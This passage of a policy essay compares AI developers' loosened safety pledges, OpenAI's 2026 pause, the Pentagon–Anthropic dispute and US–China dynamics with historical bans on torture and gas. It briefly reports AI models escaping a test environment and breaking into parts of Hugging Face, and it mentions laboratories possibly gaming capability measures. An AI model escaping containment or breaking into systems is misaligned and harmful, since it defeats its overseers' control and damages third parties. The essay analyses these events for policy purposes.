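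Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Semafor reports that one executive was blunter, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

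Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones move on, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule in anticipation, but it did so openly and explained that it had rejected the alternative of defining its higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy. The Office of Legal Counsel took a similar approach to that alternative in 2002, when it kept the ban on torture but narrowed the definition of the word. Anthropic acted more like Finland and the Baltic states, which announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty and gave their reasons.

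Anthropic lost trust despite its openness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety pledges worthless. He also repeats the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

### The case against pausing alone

The companies argue in their defence that a lone pause would not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one stopped to improve its safeguards while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow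 development without help from regulators.

The argument against pausing alone is stronger than the corresponding one about torture. A prisoner suffers the same wrong whether or not other governments torture, but the danger from AI is shared, so other developers can cancel out one developer's restraint. The argument holds only if rivals are less careful and would not slow down in response, and if the company considering a pause does more for safety by staying in front than it undermines by adding to the pressure on everyone else. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that last condition about itself because it also earns money by staying in front.

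Some of the policy's promises depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. The contents list of the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still includes the appendix on competitors. Anthropic has also clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

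The Geneva Protocol also rested on conditional promises, but they grew into a stronger norm. Such promises work only if each side can see what the others are doing. A gas attack is hard to miss, whereas a company can train a dangerous model without outsiders knowing.

Events in 2026 tested the claim that a company cannot stop alone. In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then determined that another unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and in August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the company's first pause over safety and that it had committed to such a pause in its own framework. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts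 at tasks, for longer. It says it restarted that run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

A written pledge therefore did make a leading company pause, but only briefly and for only part of the work. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the changes as a tightening, which fits the stricter monitoring it announced, but a company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to constrain the company could also weaken the rule.

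Its rivals did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safety guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. All the leading companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a global pause in June.

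### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, ASIS International reports. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. By mid-February the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

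Anthropic refused to give way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons could not yet match the judgment of trained troops and that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. He said the Pentagon had threatened to remove the company from its systems and to label it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. The Pentagon had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to the armed forces and another that it is an essential supplier.

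Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The dispute put a $200 million contract at risk. President Trump then told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company, according to Built In. By March Anthropic was fighting the designation in court, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

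If the Pentagon wanted neither of the forbidden uses, the dispute was over who decides. The Pentagon has a fair argument, because elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces act and a software supplier does not. But "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only where the law does, and no American statute forbids autonomous weapons. ASIS International points out that the Pentagon could change its own policies on them. After 2001, executive branch lawyers stretched the law even where it explicitly banned torture. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable if Congress had set guidelines, and that the matter was "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute".

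Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands in an open letter quoted in Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). They resemble the military lawyers who objected to harsh interrogation in 2003, because both groups know the practice they object to from their work but cannot overrule the people who decide.

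### The triggers in the United States and China

Neither country has suffered a shock from AI comparable to 11 September. The closest event in the United States was the series of break-ins by companies' own models in the summer of 2026, which mostly encouraged caution. OpenAI paused, and lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

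A shock from a rival could have the opposite effect. In late January 2025 American technology shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump called it a wake-up call. Google dropped its weapons pledge about a week later. The timing is weak evidence that DeepSeek caused the change, because Google did not name the company and had probably been revising its principles for more than a week. Chinese leaders faced a shock in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips. The restrictions gave them a reason to build a domestic chip industry, but they had no limit on AI development to abandon.

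Fear of losing is the trigger with the best evidence, at least among American companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all explained their changes by what competitors were doing or might do, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Google cited competition between countries, but OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy refer to rival developers in general, and most of their closest rivals are other American companies. An American law could bind all of those American companies, so the United States could remove much of this pressure without China's agreement.

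In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is partly rhetoric. He finds little public evidence that the Chinese government has been racing to build it, and argues that American talk of a race can bring on the competition it describes. China does want to lead in AI, and a 2017 plan set 2030 as the target, but its policy has focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. His argument is harder to apply to AI companies, whose rivalry is real. It is also hard to test from outside, because a government racing in secret would look much the same.

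With AI, the belief that the forbidden act works becomes the stronger belief that whoever builds the most advanced system first will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. This belief has serious adherents in the United States. Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to win other countries over. Anthropic's policy lists "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" among the possible results of automating research. The belief is less common in Chinese official writing, though the Chinese armed forces openly want AI for their own modernisation.

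D'Ambruoso's idea that a ban can advertise the forbidden act applies fairly well to AI. Campaigners argue that superintelligence is too powerful for anyone to control, but a frightened official may hear only that it is powerful and conclude that his country must have it first. Officials made the same inference about torture on poor evidence. Nobody knows whether the inference would be right about AI, because nobody has yet used a superintelligent system against a rival state.

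AI capability thresholds are vague, as is the legal definition of torture. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The word "severe" in the definition of torture gave lawyers similar room for interpretation in 2002. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, whereas the lawyers resolved their doubts in favour of the interrogators.

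China offers a clearer case of a definition that works as an exemption. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that they supported a ban on using them, but defined these weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people do not expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so such a ban would affect almost no real programme.

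Secrecy is greater around AI than it was around either older ban. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories. It proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for similar incidents.

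Many Chinese developers publish their finished models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them. Outsiders learn much less about how those companies train their models, and almost nothing about military projects. An agreement between the United States and China would need something like the OPCW's inspectors. A training run is easier to hide than a chemical plant, though the largest data centres are visible from space.

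Punishment for breaking a pledge is light in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules, so the pledges did help to produce firmer rules. In OpenAI (2026), the company explains how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. But under the Californian law, a developer can lawfully weaken its framework or withdraw an inconvenient promise, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

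Anthropic stood to lose 200 times that maximum penalty for keeping a limit. Low expected punishment made breaches easier in the torture and gas cases, but here a government punished the party that held back.

Chinese companies face a stronger regulator. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and officials can close services they object to. These rules mainly concern political content and social stability. They restrain companies but not the state, so they would not stop the government from building a dangerous system itself.

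Russia protected Syria from the Security Council, but neither the United States nor China would need a protector, because each has its own veto there. Each can also shield its companies by refusing outside supervision. A smaller state that hosted a reckless developer would be in Syria's position only if the United States or China chose to defend it, and so far there is no clear case of this.

### Signs that a limit may form

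On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that even a well-behaved system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

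OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a measure of intelligence, and had published the company's own record on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

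Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its record too and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that laboratories must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he doubted that perplexity could be the basis for a limit, because it captures only the first stage of training and misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Laboratories could game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. A precise number can therefore leave as large a gap as a vague word, just as the organ-failure test for torture left room for waterboarding.

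Two rivals have published information that helps their competitors, which is better evidence of good faith than signing a letter. It also fits what they said when they loosened their own pledges, that they wanted restraint but did not want to hold back alone. The proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should fall or who would check compliance. Restraint will be harder to maintain if a company outside the agreement passes a limit first, because OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's appendix both make it depend on what rivals do.

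Governments have done less. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. No such prohibition exists yet, and Congress has not passed the bill. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

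In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not set policy, and the party may have had several reasons for publishing it, but its publication makes it harder for Americans to argue that China's leaders would never take the danger seriously.

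Security pressure can therefore help build a norm as well as break one, depending on what officials fear. Americans after 2001 feared al-Qaeda, and Assad feared the rebels, so torture and gas looked like protection. AI can look like both protection against a rival and the threat itself. To some extent, so did gas after 1918, because armies had learned that it could blow back on their own troops.

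The Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both came after people had seen the harm chemical weapons do. States made the Hague promise of 1899 before they had any gas shells to give up, and it soon failed. No company admits to having a superintelligent system, so a company that promised now to limit one would also give up little.
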